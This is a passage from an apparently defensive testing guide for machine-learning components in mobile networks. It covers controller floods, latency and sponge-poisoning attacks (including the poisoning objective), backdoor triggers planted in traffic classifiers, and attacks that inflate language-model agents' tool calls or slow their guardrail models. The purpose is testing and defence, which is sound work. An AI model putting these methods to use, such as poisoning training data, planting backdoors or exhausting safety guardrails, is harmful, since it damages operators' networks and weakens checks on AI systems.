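| 180 | 50 ms | 14% |
| 190 | 100 ms | 37% |
| 199 | 1 s | 90% |

The formula does not apply at 200 or more arrivals a second, because the queue never reaches a steady length. At 220, it grows by 20 requests a second. After a minute, 1,200 requests are waiting, which is 6 seconds of work. If arrivals then fall to 150 a second, the controller can clear only 50 requests of the backlog each second and needs 24 seconds to recover.

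The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate and that one server handles them in order. Service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. The queue has no size limit, and no request gives up. Real controllers violate most of these assumptions. If every request took exactly 5 milliseconds, the mean delay at 199 arrivals per second would be about half a second. Bursts lengthen the delay, and programs that resend after a timeout add requests when the controller has the least spare capacity. The formula also doesn't account for crashes. It still helps in deciding where to test, because small increases in load lengthen the delay most near capacity. Inputs that need more computation have the same effect as extra requests because they lower the service rate.

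Some published load tests do not measure delay when inputs arrive almost as fast as the system can process them. Yu and Kim gave a detection xApp up to 80,000 inputs and measured how long it took to process them. With three of their four neural networks, the time rose in proportion to the number of inputs and stayed below a second. The fourth, a Transformer, exhausted its allotted resources at about 20,000 inputs. The results help with sizing the platform, but the test varied the number of inputs, not the rate at which new ones arrived while others waited. An xApp whose processing time rises in proportion to the number of inputs could still miss most of its deadlines at 95% of capacity.

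### Running the load test

The test should run in a test cell, which is a base station, controller and phones with no connection to paying subscribers. The cell should have the same software versions and resource limits as the live network. Versions matter because the two OSC releases in the Delft study failed in different ways.

First, the tester measures normal load on the live network for a week or more. The tester records each xApp's subscription requests per second, each base station's connection attempts and the share that complete, and the delay at every step from measurement to command. The period should include the busiest hour and, if possible, a software update, because base stations then restart and reconnect, which is when the flood against the newer OSC release did its damage.

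The tester then raises one kind of load at a time in the test cell, using smaller steps as delay starts to climb, and holds each step until the delay settles or clearly keeps growing. Besides steady floods, the test should include short bursts and long, slow runs of unfinished connections, followed by combinations of these.

At each step, the tester records missed deadlines and stale inputs. A decision that never arrives counts as a missed deadline; otherwise the results would look better when the controller starts dropping work. The age of an input is the time of the decision minus the time of the measurement. Suppose the allocation xApp should receive new indicators every 250 milliseconds, but its reports arrive 3 seconds late. It may still respond within 5 milliseconds of reading a report and pass a response-time test, while dividing the blocks according to demand from 12 reporting periods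 ago.

The operator should choose the pass mark before the test. If it accepts 1% of requests taking longer than 100 milliseconds, the hypothetical controller has a usable capacity of about 154 requests a second, compared with the 200 that a supplier might quote.

To check isolation, the tester runs an important xApp at normal load, starts a second xApp that floods the controller, and compares the first xApp's delays and input ages before and after the flood starts. The tester has to repeat this for each shared resource: processor, memory, database, message router and subscription manager. Separate cores were enough to protect the second base station in Liu and colleagues' work, but two xApps with separate cores can still wait in the same subscription queue.

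Finally, the tester stops the flood and times the recovery, restarting the controller first and then the base station if necessary. The operator needs to know before an incident whether recovery will disconnect everybody.

### What the defences stop

The defence that Klement and colleagues built for FlexRIC limits how many subscriptions each xApp may hold at once, and the controller ignores requests above that limit. They call this rate limiting, but it is a quota, since a rate limit restricts how many requests an application may send per second. FlexRIC stayed up in their first load tests.

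Enforcing a quota added little delay. Mean handling time rose from 0.062 milliseconds to 0.073 with a quota of 10 subscriptions and 0.075 with a quota of 100, and the researchers put the overhead at no more than 0.015 milliseconds. Handling times also became more variable, with the standard deviation rising from 0.011 milliseconds to about 0.076, but that hardly matters in a 10-millisecond loop.

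The controller still has to receive and check the excess requests, and Klement and colleagues concede that legitimate requests may be delayed during an attack. Even with a quota, several xApps could also overload the controller together. Klement and colleagues consider it very unlikely that many xApps would be malicious at once. They suggest adding authentication and a rate limit suited to each xApp's job, but they tested neither. The limits would have to account for the combined request rate, because twenty xApps allowed 10 requests a second each could use the hypothetical controller's full capacity of 200 requests a second without exceeding their limits.

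Checking messages against the protocol's allowed states can stop malformed or out-of-order messages by rejecting any that should not occur at that stage of a procedure. But the subscription flood consisted of valid requests, and every connection in a signalling storm also starts with valid requests. A storm is recognisable only over many attempts, as connections fail to progress. None of these studies measures a message-by-message check on its own.

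StormShield, the xApp by Giustini and colleagues, flags a possible attack when a base station receives more than three connection requests in 100 milliseconds and fewer than a quarter of the connection procedures are completed. It then looks for a dense group of requests with nearly the same signal strength and travel time, which suggests a single device, and the base station refuses new requests that match. A crowd of real users differs from an attack because most of their connections are completed and their signals come from many places.

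StormShield stopped the attack before the records ran out in 92% to 100% of runs, measured in sets of 12. Detection and blocking took 91 milliseconds with one attacker and 122 milliseconds with two. In 17% to 25% of runs, it also blocked the only legitimate phone because that phone's signal resembled the attacker's. Across five positions, the phone connected on the first attempt 80% of the time on average.

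StormShield's accuracy depends heavily on its request threshold. With a threshold of ten requests instead of three, it missed 71% of attacks, as expected, since the attacker averaged only 4.6 requests in each 100 milliseconds. With a threshold of one, it raised false alarms in 14% of the runs without an attack.

A slower attack could stay below the threshold. If a base station held each unfinished record for one second (a hypothetical figure), 16 requests a second would keep all 16 records occupied while averaging only 1.6 requests per 100 milliseconds. StormShield's rule would also miss the reboot storm of Abed Zadeh and colleagues, because the modems completed each connection before dropping it, and the rule would treat that as normal or heavy legitimate use. Giustini and colleagues leave attackers who complete authentication to future work.

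RadioShield detects storms at the radio edge, in the distributed unit. Its best model distinguished storms from normal traffic with 99.43% accuracy using radio measurements, compared with 97.88% using messages from higher in the network. The gap was much larger for identifying the type of storm, where accuracy reached 99.53% with radio measurements but stayed below 59% for every model using the higher-level messages. Knowing the type helps an operator decide whether to block a device or repair a failing unit.

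The measurements by Abed Zadeh and colleagues do not support their claim that this approach lets a network halt a storm microseconds after it begins. The model calculates an answer in microseconds, but each row of its radio data summarises a full second. The storm of Giustini and colleagues filled a base station in a third of a second. RadioShield also doesn't yet block anything, and the tests used only three devices.

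Another approach moves suspected attackers into a separate slice of the network. Yu and Kim summarise two such systems. SliceX, which gives flooding devices a slice with no radio resources, cut the worst delay during an attack from over 7 seconds to about 2.3 seconds. ZTRAN, which adds authentication, reduced the share of abnormal delays from 50% to 6.6%. Both rely on fixed thresholds, so a patient attacker may stay below them.

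| Defence | Flood from one xApp | Unfinished connections | Repeated complete connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription quota | Prevented the crash in FlexRIC | No effect | No effect |
| Message-by-message state check | Passes valid requests | Passes valid requests | Passes valid requests |
| StormShield | Not designed for it | Blocked most attacks | Likely to miss them |
| RadioShield | Not designed for it | Not tested | Detected, not blocked |

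These defences have been tested least on surges of legitimate connections. After a power cut, thousands of phones may try to reconnect within minutes, some failing repeatedly because of a poor signal. A plain rate limit would turn many away. StormShield should let most of them through, but its attack tests included only one legitimate phone, and Abed Zadeh and colleagues have not yet tested a surge. An operator considering any of these defences should therefore repeat the load test with the defence on and only legitimate devices connecting, and count how many it refuses.

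## Testing whether inputs or training data can make a model slow

Limiting the number of requests protects a model only if every request takes about the same amount of computation to answer. In a latency attack, the inputs look ordinary and arrive at an ordinary rate, but each one makes the model do far more computation than usual. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares these attacks with older ones on conventional software, in which a few well-chosen inputs make a hash table or a text-matching rule extremely slow.

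Network equipment without a learned model can be slowed in the same way. Open vSwitch, a software switch used in cloud data centres, finds the rule for each packet by searching groups of rules one after another. *On the Feasibility and Enhancement of the Tuple Space Explosion Attack* (Csikor, Ujawane and Divakaran, 2020) studies legitimate-looking packets that make this search much longer for everybody. With one build of the switch, less than 1 megabit per second of such traffic cut performance to 1% of normal. Another build resisted better because it ranks the groups before searching, but the researchers then changed the attack to defeat the ranking.

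### Zeros, exits and long answers

Shumailov and colleagues began the research on neural networks with *Sponge Examples*, a study of inputs that increase a model's energy use and running time. According to Gu and colleagues, these inputs often increased both about 30-fold in language models and slowed a cloud translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect on image models was much smaller. A later study measured at most about 3% more energy use on the image classifiers it tested and could not reproduce the original results.

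The results differ so much because the inputs increase time and energy use in different ways. Attacks on image models reduce the number of zeros in the network's calculations. Each unit of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on a number called its activation. In many networks, a negative sum becomes an activation of zero. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to the answer, so some specialised chips skip it. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a measurement that 44% of a network's operations on average involve zeros, and a chip that reached 1.37 times the throughput at half the energy by skipping them. An input that leaves few activations at zero cancels those savings. It has little effect on ordinary graphics processors, which generally do not skip scattered zeros.

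Early-exit networks have a different weakness. They answer as soon as they are confident enough, so easy inputs pass through only a few layers. DeepSloth, an attack that Gu and colleagues review, changes images slightly to keep the confidence low. In its developers' test on a network with its first layers on a small device and the rest in the cloud, the attack sent 96% of images to the cloud on one dataset and 99.97% on another. Average latency rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on the first dataset (22 times) and from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds on the second (1.5 times). The slowdown was larger on the first because more of its images had exited early before the attack. Text that attackers had altered to fool a classifier also slowed early-exit language models, so ordinary evasion can cause a slowdown by accident.

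Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until they produce an end marker or reach a limit, and each token requires another step of computation. In tests of machine translation, changing a single character or token raised processing time by 85% to 3,153%. The slowdown depends largely on the configured output limit. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

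### Training a model to be slow

Sponge poisoning makes a model do more computation on every input, so the attacker does not need special inputs. Cinà and colleagues imagine a customer who outsources training and checks the finished model's accuracy on private data before accepting it. The attacker could also be a participant in federated learning.

The attacker chooses the parameters w that minimise

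sum of L(x, y, w) over all training samples − λ × sum of E(x, w) over the attacker's samples

L is the ordinary training loss, which is large when the model's answer for input x differs from the correct label y. Keeping it preserves accuracy. E approximates the number of units that are active (not zero) when the model processes x. Because E is subtracted, activating more units improves the training objective. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the attacker will risk to make the model do more work. The second sum covers only the samples whose training updates the attacker controls, which were 5% or 15% of the samples in the experiments.

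An exact count of active units jumps from 0 to 1, which gives training no slope to follow. Cinà and colleagues therefore add up a smooth substitute over every activation a:

a² / (a² + σ)

With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 adds nothing, one of 0.01 adds 0.5, and one of 0.1 adds 0.99. Making a unit slightly active therefore adds almost as much as making it very active. Shumailov and colleagues had instead measured the activations' size. When Cinà and colleagues trained with that measure, energy use hardly rose and often fell, and one network's accuracy dropped from 77% to 19%.

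They tested the attack on two image classifiers, ResNet18 (about 11 million parameters) and VGG16 (about 138 million). The table shows the results for the stronger settings of λ, with the attacker controlling 5% of updates.

| Images and network | Accuracy, untampered | Accuracy, poisoned | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, ResNet18 | 92.3% | 90.6% | 22% |
| Everyday objects, VGG16 | 88.0% | 87.6% | 29% |
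| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 25% |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 93.3% | 90.9% | 34% |
| Faces, ResNet18 | 76.2% | 78.7% | 45% |
| Faces, VGG16 | 77.1% | 79.6% | 56% |

Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points and rose on the faces. Controlling 15% of updates made little difference.

A tester can calculate the most this attack could increase a model's energy use. The untampered VGG16 for faces used 62.7% of the energy it would have used without skipping zeros, so even with every unit active, its energy use could rise by a factor of only 1 / 0.627, or 1.59. The strongest attack reached 1.57. These energy figures come from a simulated chip, however, and Cinà and colleagues did not measure how much longer the models took to produce an output.

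An energy limit in the purchase contract gives limited protection, because the attacker can lower λ until the model just meets it. The buyer would also struggle to choose a strict limit, because the untampered models ranged from 63% to 77% of full energy use. Cinà and colleagues can reverse the effect by training further with a plus sign in front of λ, but this takes computing time that a customer who outsourced training may not have.

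Later attacks are harder to notice. Gu and colleagues describe SkipSponge, which edits a trained model directly and needs less than 1% of the training data, although it raises energy use by only 1.4% to 13.1%. In another attack, the model does extra computation only when the input contains a trigger.

### Which network models are exposed

Gu and colleagues tabulate 40 published latency attacks, nearly all on models that process language, images or other sensor data. None targets an intrusion detector, a traffic classifier or an agent for network operations. The networking papers below describe how processing time varies in normal use, or mention an attack without testing it, so they suggest what to test but don't show how well an attack would work.

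Many network models are at little risk of being slowed. If the allocation xApp took ten indicators as input, passing them through its two hidden layers of 64 units to choose among 21 divisions would require 10 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 21 = 6,080 multiplications, whatever the indicators' values. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, describe the number of such operations in a dense network as essentially independent of the input. They add that an attempt to slow an object detector's own layers with a single fixed pattern failed. A random forest is also fairly safe, since each tree makes at most as many comparisons as it has levels.

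Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked spiking neural networks, in which units exchange occasional pulses and the chip does work only when a pulse arrives. Altered inputs raised the chip's work by 1.5 to 2.6 times and left at least 98% of the answers unchanged. They assumed the attacker knew all the network's parameters.

With a small dense model, processing time is more likely to vary in the surrounding software than in the model itself. *Practical Performance of a Distributed Processing Framework for Machine-Learning-based NIDS* (2024) describes an intrusion detector built with five different classifiers and reports bottlenecks in the program that assembles packets into sessions, the one that runs the classifier and the one that stores the results. A test that times only the classifier would miss the first and third.

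Flow tables need a separate test. *pForest* (2019) presents a random forest that runs inside a network switch, and acknowledges that an attacker could exhaust the switch's memory by opening many flows. The switch reuses the entries of idle flows, which helps unless the attacker keeps each flow active with an occasional packet. *immUNITY* (2026) reports that the flow table in another design became overloaded even at modest traffic rates. The switch then fell back on a less accurate classifier that examines packets individually and may miss more complex attacks. Filling a table takes many flows, so this is partly a flooding attack, but it doesn't require heavy traffic. The operator may see detection fall without any delay.

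Models that read sequences do more computation as the sequence gets longer. A Transformer with full attention compares every item with every other, so a sequence ten times as long requires a hundred times as many comparisons. If the model reads all the packets in a flow, an attacker can slow it down by keeping a connection open and sending many small packets. Models that read only a fixed number of packets, such as the first 20, don't have this problem.

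Graph models represent machines or sensors as nodes and the traffic between them as links. *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports that a standard graph attention network took 0.0113 milliseconds with 32 nodes and 1.37 milliseconds with 1,536, so a graph 48 times as large took about 121 times as long. An attacker who can invent addresses might be able to add nodes and slow the model, although even the longer delay would fit easily within most control loops.

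Attacks on early exits would be the closest parallel to the attacks on image models. *EagerNet* (2020) presents an intrusion detector that classifies a flow as soon as its confidence is high enough, which for most flows requires only the first layers. *Robust DDoS-Attack Classification with 3D CNNs Against Adversarial Methods* (2025) proposes an early exit for a flooding-attack classifier that converts traffic into a sequence of eight frames. Processing the full sequence takes about 92 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 38 milliseconds for an early exit. An attacker who prevented the early exit would therefore make each affected sample take about 2.4 times as long. Neither paper tests such an attack.

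### Agents that read logs and call tools

Language-model agents vary the most in how much computation an input can require. Earlier network models took a fixed set of numbers. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026), which favours using agents to run radio networks, warns that they read text of varying length from system logs, several vendors' interfaces and data about users' devices. Anyone who can get text into one of these sources can try to increase the agent's computation.

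*From Shield to Target* (2026) sorts the methods into three groups. An attacker can hide a hard puzzle in the text, search for strings that provoke long output, or get the agent to call more tools. In OverThink, one of the puzzle attacks, reasoning models did up to 46 times as much work and still gave correct answers.

In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), the attacker controls a tool server that the agent calls. A search program edits the server's descriptions of its tools until the agent makes long chains of calls while still completing its task. This raised the cost per query by a factor of up to 658, at which a diagnosis that normally costs 20 cents would cost over $130. The researchers ran the attack in an emulator with canned tool replies and tasks that needed only one tool, so the figure may not apply to a working operations centre.

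Long text also keeps costing money after the agent has read it, because the software usually resends the whole history to the model at each step. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) calls this "persistent context amplification". If a tool returns 5,000 unnecessary tokens at step 3 of a 20-step investigation, the model reads them again in each of the remaining 17 steps, which adds 85,000 tokens. Storing the model's intermediate results can reduce this cost, but the text still takes up space that the agent needs for evidence.

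Attackers can also slow down an agent's safety checks. Many agents have a guardrail, a second model that screens text for harmful instructions. In *From Shield to Target*, Gu and colleagues describe an attack that makes the guardrail reason at length. They report that it raised token use by 13 to 63 times and latency by up to 148 times, and that one poisoned document could delay every agent that shared the guardrail.

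### How much slowdown a service can tolerate

A factor of 148 sounds worse than a factor of 2, but the smaller one may do more harm. What counts is how much time the model has to spare:

tolerable slowdown = (deadline − time of other stages) / model time

Suppose a decision must arrive within 100 milliseconds and the other stages take 60, leaving 40 for the model. A model that normally takes 8 milliseconds can take up to 5 times as long before the decision is late, but one that normally takes 25 milliseconds can take only 1.6 times as long.

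Gu and colleagues write the same rule in terms of the total time T, the deadline D and the model's share f of the total. An attack that slows the model by a factor A causes a late answer only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

For the 8-millisecond model, T is 68 milliseconds and f is 8/68, which again gives 5. Their version makes it easier to see why a large slowdown of one stage often slows the whole system by a smaller factor. An attack called SlowTrack made the object-tracking stage of a simulated car 453.8 times slower on average, but the car's whole vision system only 28.4 times slower, because tracking normally takes a few percent of the system's running time.

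The tester should compare the tolerable slowdown with the most that an attacker could achieve. If the 8-millisecond model has early exits and takes 30 milliseconds when no input exits early, an attacker can slow it by at most 3.75 times this way. That is below the tolerable slowdown of 5 times, so the attack alone cannot make the decision late. With the same deadline and other stages, the early-exit flood classifier would finish in 98 milliseconds with an early answer and 152 without one. It would meet the deadline only by answering early, so an attacker could make it late by preventing early answers.

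The formula assumes that inputs do not wait for one another. If 50 inputs arrive each second at a single copy of the model, it must process each in an average of 20 milliseconds to keep up. Suppose an attack triples the model's time on every input from 8 to 24 milliseconds. Each decision would still take 84 milliseconds on its own, but the queue would grow for as long as the attack lasted. The tolerable slowdown in this example is therefore 2.5 times rather than 5 for a sustained attack on all inputs.

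If the attacker controls a tenth of the inputs and makes each take five times as long, the average processing time becomes 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 40 = 11.2 milliseconds. The model can still keep up, though its load rises from 40% to 56%.

GateDrain, another attack that Gu and colleagues review, shows how this kind of extra load can delay other users' requests. It targets systems that answer easy inputs on a local device and send uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud, as a network operator might do with suspicious flows. The attack lowered the local model's confidence, which raised the share of inputs sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, or 2.16 times the demand, without adding any requests. With the cloud service already near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate users' requests rose by 2.26 to 12.8 times, depending on how the requests arrived.

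The time the other stages take also varies. When they take 90 milliseconds instead of 60, the 8-millisecond model can take only 1.25 times as long as usual before the total exceeds the limit. A tester should use the other stages' time from the busiest hour, not the average.

The effect of a late answer depends on the system. If the allocation xApp is late, the base station might keep the previous division of blocks for another cycle, which would often be harmless. If an intrusion detector lets unscored flows through, delaying it gets the attacker's traffic past it, just as evasion would. An assistant that advises engineers may use up its budget before delays become a problem.

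### Searching for expensive inputs

The quickest test requires no attack: the tester forces each variable part of the system to its maximum and measures how long the system takes on the hardware that will run in the live network. For an early-exit model, this means disabling the exits. For a sequence or graph model, it means submitting the longest sequence or largest graph that the software accepts. An agent should run until it reaches its limits on tokens, tool calls and time. Having no limit on input size is itself a fault.

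If the total at these maximums is within the deadline and the model can keep up with the normal arrival rate, there is little reason to search further. Otherwise, the tester needs to know whether real traffic can produce such inputs. A simple search starts with recorded flows, changes the size, timing or number of packets, keeps the slowest variants and changes those again. As in an evasion test, the tester should generate actual packets and run them through feature extraction. For hardware that skips zeros, inputs in which every value is the same are worth trying first, because research cited by Gu and colleagues found that they work as sponge examples without any search.

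Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the amount of work done as well as the time taken, because time depends on the processor and the batch size. Work can be counted in layers passed, nodes processed, flow entries searched or tokens generated. Attack inputs should be compared with normal inputs of the same size and type, chosen before the attack. Otherwise, a slow result caused by an unusually large input may look like an attack on the model. The slowest input found is not a proven worst case, since a more patient attacker may find a slower one.

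A model from an outside supplier needs a further check for sponge poisoning. The operator can train a second model of the same design on trusted data, run both on the intended chip, and compare their energy use, delay and share of non-zero activations. Comparing models of different designs would not help much, because untampered models vary widely. A test on an ordinary processor may find no difference in energy use or delay, because the attack increases them only on hardware that skips zeros. The tester should look at the slowest inputs as well as the average, in case a trigger in some of the test data causes the extra work.

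### What each defence costs

Engineers often place a limit after the step that an attacker can slow. Many object detectors first propose thousands of boxes and then remove those that overlap, and an attacker can slow the removal by causing more proposals. In an evaluation of four such attacks that Gu and colleagues discuss, the testers lowered the maximum number of boxes that the detector reports from 300 to 10, and the number reported under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. But the software applies this limit after it has compared the proposals, so the limit protects only the program that receives the boxes and does not reduce the work of removal.

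A network operator would make the same mistake by limiting an intrusion detector to 1,000 alarms an hour. The limit would help the analysts who read the alarms, but the detector would still have to process every flow.

Capping the work that enters a stage protects that stage. TrackShield, a defence against SlowTrack, limits how many objects enter the tracker's matching step. Under attack, this limit reduced tracking time from 139.90 milliseconds to 12.62. With further measures that remove likely false objects, tracking time fell to 6.27 milliseconds, and the share of late frames fell from 100% to 0.7%. The full defence added about 1 millisecond per frame. At the most aggressive setting, the tracker's accuracy score on normal video fell from 57.19 to 14.70 because the defence also discarded real objects.

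| Defence | Example in a network | What it limits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on work entering a stage | Read at most 100 packets per flow | Work in that stage | Loses information from legitimate large inputs |
| Cap on results leaving a stage | At most 1,000 alarms an hour | Work in the next stage | Drops valid results and leaves the first stage exposed |
| Timeout | Abandon a flow after 40 milliseconds | Time spent on each input | Missing answers, which an attacker can cause deliberately |
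| Monitoring of cost per input | Alarm when many flows pass through every layer | Nothing until somebody acts | False alarms and missed attacks |
| Fixed-cost model | Run every layer for every flow | Variation in the model's work | Higher cost for easy inputs |

A timeout is easy to add and works even against unknown attacks, provided the software actually stops the computation. It turns late answers into missing ones, so its value depends on how the system handles a missing answer. Researchers protected a pipeline of several models with batching, limited queues and confidence thresholds, but under an attack called AESOP, either its throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second or it discarded 96.7% of its data.

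Monitoring can reveal which source is sending inputs that slow the model, which an operator must know to block it. But monitoring is a poor first defence because legitimate hard inputs can look the same. ReasoningBomb, an attack that makes reasoning models generate very long reasoning, evaded three detectors 98.4% to 99.8% of the time in its developers' tests. Filtering inputs is also unreliable. GateDrain's developers tested twelve filters, and an attacker who adapted to them still got at least 99.8% of inputs sent to the cloud.

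A model that performs the same number of operations on every input avoids the problem, and the operator can calculate the extra computation in advance. The flood classifier would then take 92 milliseconds for every sample and could not be relied on to answer within 38. If that is too slow, a smaller model is probably a better choice than relying on early exits to meet the deadline. Fixing the number of operations still doesn't guarantee a constant running time, because other programs compete for memory and processors.

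Caps can also be unfair to legitimate users. A defence against GateDrain gave each source a quota, reserved capacity for authenticated users and limited the total from everyone else. During a flood from many false identities, it cut the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it also rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unauthenticated users, up from 2.8%.

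For language models, a limit on output tokens caps the length of the answer and most of the work of producing it, but the text the model reads needs a separate limit. Software must enforce both limits. An instruction to be brief may shorten the average answer, but the model can still write a long one, and an attacker may be able to override the instruction.

Agents also need a budget for the whole task. An agent that may write 1,000 tokens per call and make 200 calls can write 200,000 tokens without exceeding the limit on any call. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose setting an agent's execution budget, the tools it may use and the checks it must pass according to how much authority it has. When the budget runs out, an agent that only reads logs can hand its partial diagnosis to an engineer, but an agent partway through a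 configuration change needs enough budget left to finish or undo it.

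## Testing a traffic classifier or intrusion detector for a backdoor

An intrusion detector that responds on time under every load can still contain a backdoor that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. A tester can plant a backdoor in a laboratory copy of the detector and measure how much access to the training data the attack requires. Researchers have done this with several traffic classifiers since 2022, and later attacks have needed far less access than the first.

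### How a classifier learns a trigger

The standard example is BadNets, an early attack on image classifiers. *TrojanFlow* (Ning, Xin and Wu, 2022) illustrates it with handwritten digits. The attacker adds a small white triangle to the corner of some training images and labels them all "8", whatever digit they show. After training, the model classifies ordinary digits correctly but classifies any digit with the triangle as an 8. The triangle is the only thing the mislabelled images have in common, and every image with it is labelled "8", so the model can reduce its training error by treating the triangle as sufficient evidence of an 8.

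The same thing can happen with flows. A hypothetical detector adds up a score for each flow and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. Malicious flows typically score +4 and harmless ones −4. The attacker adds a timing pattern to some malicious training flows and labels them harmless. The model can match these labels only if the pattern contributes less than −4. If the pattern contributes −6, a malicious flow that contains it scores −2 and passes. Flows without the pattern keep their old scores, so accuracy on clean data does not change.

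An attacker who cannot change labels has to put the pattern into harmless flows instead. These already score −4 in the example, so the model gains little by learning the pattern. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, get around this by taking the pattern from malicious traffic. Adding such a pattern might raise a harmless flow's score from −4 to +1. The model then misclassifies that flow until it learns that this particular pattern indicates harmless traffic. A human checking the labels would find nothing wrong, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) gives as the main attraction of clean-label attacks.

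### Why traffic is harder to poison than images

A backdoor trigger in network traffic has to obey protocols, whereas an image with a triangle drawn on it is still a valid image. Severi and colleagues let their attacker add connections but not remove or change existing ones, and the added connections must have possible values, such as packet lengths within the allowed range and ports that suit the protocol. In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) copied packets into a recording without adjusting them, and the analysis program Wireshark warned of reused ports and of acknowledgements for data that was not in the recording. Healthy networks also produce some of these warnings, but a large number would give an analyst reason to look more closely.

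The attacker also controls packets, not the flow features that most models read. In the main experiments of Severi and colleagues, one row summarises all the connections a machine makes to one port within 30 seconds. To produce a particular row, the attacker has to find real connections with the right totals, minimums and maximums, and any other traffic in the same window changes the result. Some classifiers read packet sizes directly, but the operator may give them any part of a long flow, so a trigger at the end has no effect if the classifier reads only the middle.

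Labels are the third obstacle for an attacker, because operators usually assign them or get them from a security supplier. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) lists ways around this: publishing a poisoned dataset on a public site such as Kaggle or Zenodo, distributing a fake copy of a well-known dataset, and bribing the people who label data. An operator that trains only on its own traffic with its own labels rules out the first two, but it still has to consider clean-label attacks.

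### From a fifth of the data to five flows in 100,000

Ning, Xin and Wu gave their attacker the most control, letting it train the whole classifier and hand it to a victim who checks only its accuracy. They used traffic recorded from ten applications, including Netflix and Facebook chat, and two types of neural network that read the sizes of up to 256 consecutive packets. The attacker chose one application as the target. During training, 20% of the samples from the other applications were altered and relabeled as the target.

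The attack uses a second neural network, the generator, to calculate a different trigger for each flow. The researchers trained the generator and the classifier in turn, so that the generator learned to fool the classifier while adding as few bytes as possible. The resulting triggers lengthen each packet by at most one byte and increase traffic by 0.02%. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on one network and 99.8% on the other, with clean accuracy of 97.6% and 98.3%. A fixed wave-like change in packet sizes succeeded at most 62.1% of the time, and a run of 16 full-size packets at most 12.2%.

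Ning, Xin and Wu then tried five backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from image research. All five found the run of full-size packets and four found the wave, but none found the generator's per-flow triggers. These detectors search for a single pattern that changes the model's answer on many inputs, and the generator does not produce one.

Their tables compare three attacks but leave out an untampered classifier, so it is unknown how much the attacks reduce accuracy. For the packet-size classifiers, the six success rates on a second task, recognising VPN traffic, match those on the first task to the last decimal, which looks like a copying error.

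In *Feature Importance-Based Backdoor Attack in NSL-KDD* (Jang, An and colleagues, 2023), the attacker changes 5% of the training data, including the labels, but does not run the training. NSL-KDD is a public dataset of 125,973 training and 22,544 test records, each with 41 features. The researchers changed one feature, the connection's status flag, to a value that a decision tree associated with normal traffic, and relabelled the records as normal. The attack success rate was 87% on AlertNet, a neural network with five hidden layers, and between 96% and 99.5% on three simpler models. AlertNet's accuracy was 80% with or without the poisoning. When the researchers instead used a feature of low importance in the decision tree, the success rate on AlertNet fell to 10%.

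They also used an outlier detector to check whether the altered records stood out, and it identified 674 of the 1,713 triggered test records (39%). With a more common flag value, it identified only 281, but the attack's success rate on AlertNet fell to 61.4%. For this kind of trigger, an attacker has to accept a lower success rate to reduce the risk of detection.

These success rates may overstate what the models learned, because the value Jang and colleagues chose is typical of normal traffic and might fool an untampered model too. They do not report how an untampered model classified the same altered records. They also edited the records directly and left producing matching packets to future work.

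Severi and colleagues studied an attacker who cannot control the labels and must use real connections. The attacker has a small sample of similar traffic, finds the eight features that best separate malicious from harmless flows, and looks for a short series of recorded connections that gives those features the desired values. Infected machines then make these connections alongside harmless traffic that the operator will collect for training. Ranking the features with a decision tree trained on the attacker's own sample worked at least as well, on average, as ranking them by querying the victim's model, so an attacker may not need to query that model before the attack.

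On CTU-13, a dataset with botnet traffic from a university network, the attack succeeded up to 70% of the time against boosted decision trees with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, and 95% of the time with 1%. A small neural network resisted somewhat better. The F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, changed on clean data by less than 0.037 on average across the experiments. Severi and colleagues measured the attack's success only on test samples that an untampered model had classified correctly, which excludes attacks the detector would have missed anyway.

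The poisoned samples were hard to find. An Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, had an F1 score below 0.02 and an area under the precision-recall curve between 0.045 and 0.099. If 1% of the samples were poisoned, guessing would give an area of about 0.01, so the detector did better than chance, but most of its alarms would have been false. By a measure of statistical distance, the poisoning also changed the training data less than the training data already differed from the test data.

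Changing the features made much more difference. When an autoencoder (a network that learns a compact summary of the traffic) supplied the features, the attack succeeded 6.6% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and 63.4% of the time with 10% poisoned. The trigger also had to fill 50 of every 100 connections.

Chathoth and Lee applied the attack to raw packets. Their attacker controls one device and contributes only harmless traffic with bursts of extra packets. The attacker knows which features the detector uses but cannot alter the program that computes them. The researchers used recordings from an industrial control system and nine household and office devices, with a detector that computes 115 traffic statistics.

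With 2% of the training data poisoned, attack success ranged from 78% to 98% for the industrial attacks. It was between 92% and 98% for three of the attacks on connected devices but only 39% for Mirai, a botnet. In a comparison of several network designs with 10% of the data poisoned, each was at least 99% accurate on clean data. The paper's claim that 1% or less is enough has weaker support, because the success rates it states are for 2% and its plots combine poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%.

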